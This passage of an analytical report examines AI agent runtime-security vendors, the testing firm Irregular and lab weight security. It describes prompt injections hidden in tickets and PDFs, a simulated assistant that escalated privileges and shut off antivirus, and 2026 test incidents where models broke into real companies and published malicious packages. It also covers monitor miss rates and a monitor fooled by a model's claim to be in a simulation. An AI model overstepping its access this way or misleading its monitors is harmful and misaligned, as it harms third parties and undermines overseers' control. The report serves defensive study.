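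Before the request reaches Salesforce, a gate between the agent and its tools collects facts about the request, including which agent is making it, for which user, what the agent is trying to do to which record, what task it is working on and what it has already done in this session. The gate compares these facts with the company's policy. In Ernstberger's example, a support agent may read one customer's record if the active support ticket belongs to that customer. The request meets this condition, so the gate issues a credential that only permits reading account records and expires after five minutes.

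Later the agent reads a ticket in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to export every customer record to an outside address. The agent's login might permit the export, but the policy forbids support agents from exporting in bulk, so the gate blocks the request before it reaches Salesforce. The policy can also require a person's approval for some actions, such as sending an invoice. The gate logs every request, who made it, the decision, the reason and the version of the policy that applied.

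Kontext's published software does less than the essay describes. The documentation by Kontext (2026) for a September version covers the agents Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex. The software can stop an action only at points where the agent pauses and waits for an answer, and the company says the software may receive reports of actions it can't stop. Customers start in a monitoring mode like the one in Check Point's guardrail. Once they switch to enforcement, fixed rules determine which actions are allowed. The documentation lists the possible outcomes as "allow", "deny" and, in monitoring mode, "would deny", with no option to ask a person.

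Asking a person to approve an agent's actions may not add much protection. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the requests it shows them. Most of those requests are probably safe, but someone who has clicked "approve" 30 times in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one closely.

### What each design can miss

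A product that inspects inputs can stop an attack before the agent reads it, but it can also miss attacks because attackers adapt to it, as they do to any other prompt filter. A worse limitation for containment is that it checks only for harmful outside influences, so it can't detect when an agent reads only harmless text and then decides to do something harmful.

Inspecting actions avoids that problem, because the export of a customer database looks the same whatever caused it. But the supervising software has to be able to see the action. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on fixed rules that software checks before each tool call, quotes security guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA that "application-level controls are insufficient", because an application can no longer monitor what happens once it hands control to another program. Products that learn an agent's normal behaviour may also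 flag a legitimate new task because it is unusual. If the agent was already reading too many files during the learning period, they may accept that as normal.

Other products control the agent's identity and credentials. SC Media describes Rig Security, which raised $12 million to deal with agents that work under employees' logins. The agent's actions then look exactly like the employee's in the company's logs. Rig tries to tell them apart and can isolate the agent's session from the user's. Knowing who is acting helps with investigations and lets a company give an agent fewer rights than the employee, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the rights it needs for its work.

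Some of the software that agents rely on makes identity checks harder. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined the code of MCP servers in public repositories and found that many reuse an earlier authorisation without checking who is calling now. Even if a company sets careful rules for each agent, such a server could let every agent use a permission granted to one. The study tested no live systems, so it does not show how often attackers have exploited this.

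### Agents with more access than they need

Credentials limit an agent only if they are narrow, and several studies suggest that they rarely are. Security engineers use the term least privilege for the principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives ordinary examples of excessive access, such as an email summariser that can delete and send messages, or a file tool that can read a whole home directory when it needs one project folder. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because developers request more when they add a feature and don't give up those permissions when they remove the feature.

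Published add-ons have the same fault. *SkillScope* (2026) found thousands of skills that do more than the user's task calls for, and about 45% of them collected or exposed more data than they needed.

Companies gave people and ordinary software too much access long before they had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the accounts it examined used only 1% of their permissions. The paper observes that excess access persists because most of the people and programs that have it never use it. Agents may be more likely to use it. In another study the paper cites, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with excess access more than 30% of the time when one with less access would have worked.

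Outsiders can exploit this readiness. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gave agents 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data, then tried to hijack their privileges in 50 test cases. On average, the attacks succeeded about 91% of the time against agents that decide one step at a time and 79% of the time against agents that write a plan first. Planning seems to help a little, perhaps because a new instruction has to displace the existing plan. The tested agents had no supervisor like Kontext's, and a rule against the attempted action would have stopped some of the successful attacks.

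### A hidden instruction and an agent's own choice

According to Rein's account, relayed by The Paypers, its software stopped such an attack at a customer, a global company. The company's onboarding agent opened a PDF with hidden instructions to act outside its role, and Rein says its software detected and blocked the action. Rein doesn't name the customer, and the account doesn't describe what the agent tried to do. As a hypothetical example, the agent might set up new employees in the company's systems, and the hidden text might tell it to fetch everybody's salary records.

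Now suppose the PDF is clean. The agent has to enter a new employee's pay, cannot find the figure, and decides to estimate it from everyone else's. It makes the same request for the salary records, this time because it chose that way to complete its task.

| Check | Hidden text asks for the records | Agent decides to ask for them |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the PDF for instructions | May catch it | Nothing to find |
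| Limit which records an onboarding agent may read | Catches it | Catches it |
| Issue a credential that excludes salary data | Catches it | Catches it |
| Compare the request with the agent's usual behaviour | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Examine the agent's stated reasons | May catch it | Depends on how candid and complete they are |
| Ask a person | Depends on the person's attention | Depends on the person's attention |

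The second and third checks work in both cases because they don't depend on where the idea came from. They only require the company to have written the rule in advance, which is easier for salary records than for an action nobody anticipated.

Supervision software gives less protection when an agent makes a forbidden request on its own than when an outsider's hidden instructions prompt it, because screening has no instructions to catch. In a hypothetical product, screening catches 80% of hidden instructions and checks on actions catch 70% of forbidden requests. If the two fail independently, 6% of the outsider's attacks get through, compared with 30% of the forbidden requests the agent makes on its own. A vendor that tested only with hidden instructions would report the 6% figure.

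The two cases also call for different responses, so the security team needs to know which one happened. After an attack, the company can delete the PDF and block its sender. If the agent came up with the request itself, the cause is in the model or in how the company set its task, and the agent may look for another way to get the figure. Kontext's log would show that the agent requested the records and which rule blocked the request, but Kontext does not store the model's reasoning or the full conversation. An investigator would need another record to tell whether the PDF contained the instruction to request them.

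Both versions are still easier than the hardest containment problem. The onboarding agent makes its requests openly, but a model working against its developer would have reason to avoid requests it expected a rule to block.

### Tests by outsiders and by a lab

None of the six startups cites an independent test of its product in its announcement. Straiker claims detection accuracy above 98% but doesn't say how it measured this. It also reports that 91% of successful attacks on productivity agents ended with data leaving unnoticed. This figure excludes failed attacks, so a buyer can't tell from it how often attacks succeed.

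*AgentCanary* (2026) tested similar software by adding three open-source runtime defences to agents built on five open-weight models. The defences sometimes made the agents safer but less useful, and occasionally the agents did worse with a defence than without one. A company therefore has to test such a product on its own model and work before relying on it. Larger independent exercises have concentrated on the models. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. The competition measured how well the models resist attack, which might help a company choose one, but it did not test the products that supervise agents.

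The most useful figures on a supervisor come from Anthropic, which built its own. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who had to approve every command eventually stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier model decides for them by sorting actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's results, lists what the default rules block: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing the boundary of trusted systems, and bypassing review or affecting other people. A lab could start from almost the same list to contain an agent on its own network.

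The classifier works in two stages. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also made the system miss more of what it should have caught. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% for simulated data theft, and from 6.6% to 17% for real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went further than its user had asked. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

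Overeager actions happen without an attack, as if the salary request had contained no hidden text. The system missed them about three times as often as it missed simulated theft. The comparison is rough because the overeager actions were real and the thefts were synthetic, but it is one of the few published measurements of how a supervisor handles an agent that nobody has attacked.

Anthropic's trade-off makes sense for programmers, who would turn off a supervisor that interrupted them 850 times in 10,000 actions. The company does not intend auto mode for situations that require zero risk, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who approved requests by hand, and that its performance held up when outside testers attacked it. Those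 developers approve 97% of requests, so doing better than them is a modest achievement, but it is the right comparison for a customer choosing between the two. A lab guarding its weights might instead prefer the first stage's caution for the few actions that touch the weights, and accept the interruptions.

### What a lab could use

AIR and Straiker both begin by finding every agent in a customer's systems, along with the tools and data each one can reach. A lab needs the same inventory, because an agent missing from it may be a rogue deployment. Keeping the inventory complete is difficult even for a company that builds the agents. METR found, for example, that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls made by subagents.

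Least privilege protects model weights for the same reason it protects the salary records. An agent without permission to read the weights cannot copy them, whether a stranger asked it to or it decided to by itself. The same principle limits network access. *MCP-38* lists research agents that can connect to any outside address as a common fault, and a lab that allowed connections only to approved addresses would close many of the routes for taking weights out. Both measures are tedious to maintain, and the engineers who have maintained them for banks would know where they usually fail.

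A check is also more reliable if the agent cannot alter it. *Before the Tool Call* puts its rules outside the agent for this reason. Kontext runs on the same computer as the agent it supervises, and its documentation recommends adding a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials a program can reach. For a model that writes and runs code all day, a lab would probably want to keep the rules and logs on machines the model has no permission to administer.

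Straiker sells a "kill switch" that can cut off one agent or all of them from their tools, isolate them and preserve the evidence. A lab would want that too, but the switch only works on agents the lab knows about, so it depends on the lab's inventory of agents.

The products would be harder to bring into AI labs than the methods. They attach to software that companies use, such as Copilot Studio, Salesforce and coding assistants, and they run on the customer's systems. Labs train models on their own machines, often with code they wrote themselves, so a vendor would have to build new connections to that code. A lab would also have to give the vendor's software access to some of its most sensitive work, adding one more party it has to trust.

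Buyers' low tolerance for interruptions has also shaped the products. Straiker promises security teams protection "without becoming a blocker". The head of security at H&R Block, an American tax-preparation company, praises Rein for guardrails that don't break workflows. This preference is reasonable when a false alarm delays a customer and a missed harmful action costs a sum the company can survive. A vendor could change the settings for a lab, but its engineers will have spent most of their time making the product interrupt less.

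Most of these vendors also assume that the attacker is a person outside the company. Straiker, for example, describes somebody convincing the agent to act on their behalf with permissions that the customer gave it. Onyx and Capsule also promise to catch an agent's own mistakes or misbehaviour, which is closer to what a lab needs. However, none of the six reports a test in which the supervised model tried to evade the supervisor. Capsule's small models may judge ordinary mistakes well, but there is no public evidence on how they would do against a far more capable model that knew it was being supervised.

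Straiker is the only one of the six that says it sells to frontier labs. Shah and Kurupati write that labs use it to check new models and agents before release, and The Hacker News' *Straiker Ascend AI* (2026), an award page that promotes the product, says the labs pay for this testing. Neither source names a lab. The testing shows how outsiders might manipulate an agent once customers have it, but it doesn't supervise the agents already working inside the lab. Straiker also uses what it learns mainly to improve its enterprise product. It says that attacks its researchers find become new tests and detection rules for its customers, so a contract with a lab is partly a way to collect attack data for its other customers.

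## Irregular, a startup whose customers are the AI labs

Irregular started at the opposite end of the market from Straiker. The customers it names are frontier labs and governments, so it is a good test of whether demand from the labs can sustain a security startup.

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the Israeli company in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Lahav, the chief executive, had been an AI researcher at IBM. Omer Nevo, who runs the technology, had led AI projects at Google Research. (Sella Nevo of RAND is a different person.) Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, invested $30 million and a few weeks later joined Redpoint Ventures and others in a second round of about $50 million. The company had changed its name to Irregular by the time it announced the funding in September 2025.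 A source close to the deal put the company's value at $450 million, according to *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025).

Irregular's launch statement, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, gives annual revenue only as "millions". If that meant less than $10 million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its sales. It had 25 employees at the time. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would have cost $7.5 million a year, which the revenue may or may not have covered. The $80 million could have paid the same 25 people at that rate for more than ten years, so the company's survival does not yet prove that the labs' spending can support it.

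By 2026 Irregular was working for four of the largest labs. Its founders told Calcalist in 2025 that they already had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK government was also a client. It is less clear when Google became a paying client. Irregular said at its launch that Google DeepMind researchers had used its platform for a paper, but Google may not have paid for that. A year later, in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Omer Nevo said that Google and OpenAI had "become our clients". OpenAI had been paying since at least 2025, so he may have meant larger contracts. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that it also used Irregular.

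### Measuring how well a model can hack

Irregular mainly sells measurements of how much a model could help somebody attack a computer network, which labs want to know before they release it. Irregular builds a simulated network, gives the model a goal and records how far it gets. The goal is often to "capture the flag", which means breaking into another machine on the network and retrieving hidden information. OpenAI cited Irregular's results in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, which describe how it tested each model. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, Anthropic and the UK government use an Irregular framework called SOLVE, including to vet the risks of Claude 4.

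For one test, Irregular's engineers wrote a scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive records from the database behind its live services. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem from 14 August 2026, says that Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. It runs them on the new model and at least one other for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

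Lahav described another simulation in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*. An AI assistant had access to a company's files so that it could summarise them. An attacker who had broken into the company's Slack told the assistant to download a file, whatever it took. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, blocked the download. The assistant searched the files it could read, found a password in one of them, and used it to get more access. It repeated this until it had administrator rights, then shut Defender down. Lahav stressed that this happened in a toy environment.

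Simulations like this are closer to containment than anything the six runtime-security startups have reported, because the model works against the software that is supposed to stop it. Researchers can also rerun the simulation with a defence added or removed to see whether that defence helps.

Irregular has done less work on the defences themselves. It wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential computing and contributed to RAND's report on protecting model weights. Omer Nevo said that by September 2026 it was also helping labs to train safer models and improve their defensive abilities. Lahav argued for putting measurement first because a lab that installs strict defences before its models are dangerous enough to need them loses productivity for nothing. He said a lab should find out how fast each ability is growing and time its defences accordingly. That is sensible as long as the measurements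 come early enough and the tests are safe, but the lab still needs defences to contain the model.

### Labs first, enterprises later

In the same interview, Dean Meyer of Sequoia asked Lahav why he had not sold directly to enterprises. Lahav answered that the labs were a "temporal niche", the first organisations to face problems that everyone else would have later. By working with them, Irregular could see those problems six to 24 months ahead and have solutions ready when ordinary companies began using equally advanced models.

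Sequoia Capital made the same bet, writing that AI adoption was still early outside large or cloud-native companies, that the market for securing AI was just beginning, and that Irregular's current work would protect "the enterprises of tomorrow". An investor who believes this can pay far more for a stake in Irregular than its sales to the labs alone would justify.

Even Irregular, the startup closest to the labs, expected to sell to enterprises eventually. If that market develops as it expects, the people who now test frontier models will have a reason to spend their time on banks' agents instead. In late 2025, Lahav advised enterprises to treat AI agents as a new kind of insider risk, give them identities, and control what those identities can do. Companies like Onyx and Straiker already sell help with that, so Irregular would have to compete with them.

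A year later, the expansion had not visibly begun. Omer Nevo talked to Globes about labs and governments but mentioned no enterprise customers. Work for a few large customers was still keeping Irregular's engineers focused on frontier models.

In the interview, Lahav also described an incident relevant to what went wrong in 2026. A model in a capture-the-flag exercise tried to email the organisers for help, apparently because the challenge was too hard. The email failed because the model had made up the address. Irregular therefore knew by late 2025 that a model might look for help outside the exercise when it got stuck.

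### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The intrusion did not involve Irregular, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs had hit the same target, so together they made up three incidents.

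All six took place in environments Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

In the four related runs, Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after it failed to reach its own,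 broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first review missed it because Anthropic did not know that this group of test runs also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

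The other labs' incidents were similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had found and used credentials for it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Google's confirmation that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

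Such failures were rare, at six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though Anthropic's total may include many runs outside Irregular's environments. Irregular puts its own rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even so, a tester that runs thousands of simulations for each release will see rare events fairly often. If the rate is one in 20,000, 5,000 independent runs have a 22% chance of producing at least one incident. At one in 10,000, the chance is 39%.

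### Whether the models escaped

Irregular says in its defence that no model broke out of a working sandbox. Lahav told an audience in London that the isolation had not been set up as intended for these tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressure and called the fix "very straightforward". OpenAI agrees that its model needed no sophisticated escape, and Anthropic says that Claude used an open path and never deliberately tried to get out.

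The defence is right about the environment, so these incidents are not evidence that models can defeat a properly closed one. Constantin concludes that, because the cause was one badly configured environment rather than four labs losing control of four models, the incidents are better evidence of how labs manage a supplier than of the models' abilities.

However, Irregular overstates its case when it attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario. That explanation fits the website with the matching name, which models from several labs attacked, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Their common cause was the open connection, and a better choice of company name would not have prevented the malicious package.

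Irregular also argues that the main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the attacked website was poorly secured and most frontier models could have broken into it. That may be true of the models' abilities, but it does not account for their behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). After a closer study, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively in favour of continuing.

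Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the internal model, which had stopped by itself, and it continued the attack in most of these reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

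Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, but no one would have seen how the models behave when they can get out. A lab that plans to contain more capable models needs to know that as well as how to prevent harm.

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the models. It had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its released products because they would have interfered with the test. Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards built for ordinary customers can help contain a lab's own models.

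One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, did worse. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A check on the traffic's destination would not have relied on the model's claims.

### One supplier for four labs

A market with four or five important buyers can easily end up with one main supplier in each specialty. The labs want testers who already understand frontier models, and testers gain that understanding mostly by working with the labs. Sequoia praised Irregular for its "unprecedented access" to the labs, which is also why the same mistake affected four competitors.

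When labs share a tester, incidents are less frequent but more widespread. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance each year of leaving its environment open, a number invented for illustration. If four labs use four independent testers, there is a 34% chance that at least one lab has an incident and a one in 10,000 chance that all four do. If they share a tester, there is a 10% chance that all four have one. The average number of affected labs is the same in both cases, but sharing is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of labs affected, for example because regulators or the public lose confidence in all outside testing at once.

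Sharing a tester also means that when one lab finds a flaw, the others can learn of it without having to discover it themselves. Anthropic found the problem in its own records and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If four separate testers had had the same flaw, it might have lasted much longer.

Nobody had noticed the incidents before that. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, but it found the first three only in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not detected anything either. Irregular says such tests are hard to monitor because the models are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. The incidents also tended to happen late in a test, often after hundreds of steps.

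Judging each attack is difficult, but a test meant to run without internet access is much easier to monitor, because any traffic to a public address is a fault, whatever the model intended. An engineer can also try to reach a public website from the test machine before the model starts. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

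An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a rough comparison. AISI had deliberately given models internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, but some went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring did not prevent the incident, but AISI discovered it within three days rather than months.

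### Seven weeks of announcements

The public learned about the incidents in stages, because each lab made its own announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its first three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
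| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 7 August | The Record reports that Irregular won't say whether other customers were affected |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its postmortem |
| 18 September | Google's incident becomes public |

For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the company whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers involved. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no further details. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, which would mean it already knew about Google when it declined to answer.

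According to the postmortem's summary, Irregular waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but the main text mentions only "some of the relevant parties". Google's incident became public five weeks later.

Irregular had understandable reasons to stay silent. Labs give it access to unreleased models and expect it to protect their secrets, so it might lose a contract if it named a customer before the customer was ready. If it has five customers of equal size, losing one would cut its revenue by a fifth, whereas a security company with 100,000 customers would lose very little. The organisations whose systems the models had entered pay Irregular nothing, so it has no commercial reason to serve their interest in a full public account, although it says it made sure they were notified.

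Security experts criticised the postmortem for leaving key questions unanswered. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred in total, and finds that the post adds nothing to earlier disclosures. The second criticism is a little too strong, since the post does describe the short deadlines and the failure rate. But those details are about the tests, and the post leaves out which setting was wrong and for how long. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details about the repairs.

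Lahav wrote at much greater length about the future. Bloomberg mentions an 11,000-word post from August that did not cover the technical causes. The post was probably *The End-State Fallacy* (Lahav, 2026), which argues that AI is currently improving attacks faster than defences and proposes a strategy for speeding up the defences. The argument may well be right, but the affected organisations needed an explanation of the causes.

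### Whether the labs paid for containment

Irregular's contracts with the labs are not public, so the best evidence of what the labs were buying is what each side changed afterwards. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of a test, approves internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop. Irregular plans a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

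The labs would have had less to fix if they had already specified these things in detail and checked them. They probably paid mainly for the results and trusted that the tests were contained. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" over internet access, which is hard to imagine if both companies had approved a written specification and tested the connection.

A lab that buys results receives scores and transcripts, can compare them with its own tests, and will notice if they arrive late. The lab doesn't see whether an environment is properly closed, and when one was open, it didn't notice for months. A supplier that spent an extra day checking the network would have looked slower than one that didn't, and a day is a large part of the schedule when thousands of simulations have to run in 48 to 72 hours. Lahav's mention of time pressure fits this explanation, but the explanation is also convenient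 for him because it shifts some of the blame to his customers' deadlines.

The companies also disagree about responsibility. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular accepted part of the blame for an incorrect setting but also pointed to how its customers had set up their software. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed and that it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. That is a good approach to fixing the problem, but it does not settle who should compensate a company whose database a model has entered. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether any affected organisations were considering legal action.

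Irregular stresses that it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or a leak of any customer's data. An enterprise security company would count that as success, but here it means that the loss fell entirely on third parties. The labs and Irregular therefore had a reason to prevent it only to the extent that they expected embarrassment, lawsuits or regulation.

Irregular's strongest argument for taking some risk is that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Irregular therefore wants testers to have controlled internet access, and AISI has made a similar case. If a lab releases a dangerous model because the test was too artificial, many more people could suffer than in these incidents. But this argument only supports access that testers have chosen and can monitor, and doesn't excuse a connection that nobody knew was open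 and that the models had been told did not exist.

### Customers, funding and standards afterwards

The labs kept working with Irregular, as far as their public statements show. In August, OpenAI wrote that it looked forward to continuing the partnership, and Anthropic wrote that it looked forward to their joint work on security. Omer Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients, that its relationships with them had grown stronger, and that they were discussing deeper partnerships. He had an interest in saying so, and he gave the interview before Google's incident became public. Still, none of the four labs has announced that it is leaving. The company had doubled its staff to 50 in a year.

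On 23 September, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times its valuation a year earlier, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not final, and Irregular did not respond to questions about it. Bloomberg's later coverage of Lahav's appearance in London mentioned only the original $80 million.

A valuation of that size would be hard to justify with revenue from the labs alone. If investors eventually expect a company to be worth ten times its annual revenue, Irregular would need $150 million a year, or $30 million from each of five labs. The largest labs could afford that, but it is many times what Irregular earned from all its customers in 2025. Governments might make up part of the difference, and the new investors, like Sequoia, are probably counting on enterprises for the rest.

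The labs may have stayed because they thought the fault was partly theirs and easy to fix. They may also have had few alternatives, since a new tester would need access to the same unreleased models and time to learn how to build realistic attacks. Either way, Irregular seems to have lost little business by failing at containment. Omer Nevo even says the affair brought greater visibility and more job applicants. The threat of losing customers is therefore a weak incentive in this market, and the labs' new requirements matter more, provided somebody checks that they are met.

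Anthropic has brought in METR to investigate its four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation should produce a fuller account of Anthropic's incidents, though not necessarily of what happened in the other labs' tests.

Irregular says it has added safeguards, expanded manual review of what models do in its tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, to which OpenAI intends to contribute. Irregular knows better than most what can go wrong, but it would be helping to write the standard by which customers judge its work. OpenAI said it would also bring together national AI institutes, other evaluators and other labs to discuss shared practices. These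 organizations have less reason to be lenient with Irregular, although the labs among them would have to pay for any measures they require.

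## Data centers built to keep model weights in

Irregular mistakenly left open an internet connection that nobody knew about. A lab that wants to keep its model weights in has to close every route out, including those through its staff, its chip suppliers and the walls of its buildings. Most of what companies buy to secure their own use of AI doesn't help with this. The public plans for closing these routes come mainly from nonprofits and a government agency.

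### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND (2024) introduced the Security Levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that Dan Lahav of Irregular co-wrote. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at AI labs, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing and bribery to an armed break-in. They defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
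|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, ordinary commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
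| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers |

The same country could be the attacker at SL4 and at SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model. RAND assumes that a leading state can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful at SL5.

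An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker's resources. In announcing the report, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that a model runs on. Against a target with only basic security, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of succeeding, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also stressed that the levels were not a compliance regime. They are estimates of how much protection a set of measures gives, and don't specify how much a particular model needs.

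### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning the top level into specifications that a lab could build from. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that started a year earlier. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

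It plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. This attacker can spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that its government has built up over decades.

Stopping such an attacker would take strict controls on how researchers work. Under the draft, a researcher enters her workplace through two interlocking doors that let one person through at a time. The rooms are shielded against radio signals, and she can't bring in a phone. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and unless she has the highest clearance, someone who does must escort her. Her computer is on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system.

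Programmers can try out new code fairly freely on most of the network, inside confined machines with few privileges. The weights are kept in a separate part called a Weight Enclave, which must fit inside a single building. Any code that touches the weights must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which can't be forged without the signing key. The enclave's chips run only signed code. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so programmers can't experiment by typing commands there as they usually would. Sensitive operations on the weights need the approval of two people, at least one of them a specially cleared custodian.

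The lab also has to vet her. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of clearance, with a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, interviews with references for the top two tiers, and new checks every 13 to 18 months. They concede that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government, and that its vetting may not be good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

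Anything that comes in from outside goes first to a staging area, where software screens it for poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts and other content meant to corrupt a model. This screening is the part of the draft closest to what Lakera sold to banks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked commercial filters. A guardrail company could still find work here, since a lab would need people who have run such filters at scale and know how they fail, though the lab's own security standard describes the product as inadequate.

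The lab's own chief of security would certify that a building meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. The labs' experience with Irregular suggests it may not, because neither side had properly checked a much simpler requirement.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

If every other defence fails, the draft relies on the size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave each second, so that copying the weights takes too long to be practical even if nobody notices the theft. For weights of S bytes and a limit of R bits per second, the copy takes

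T = 8S / R seconds.

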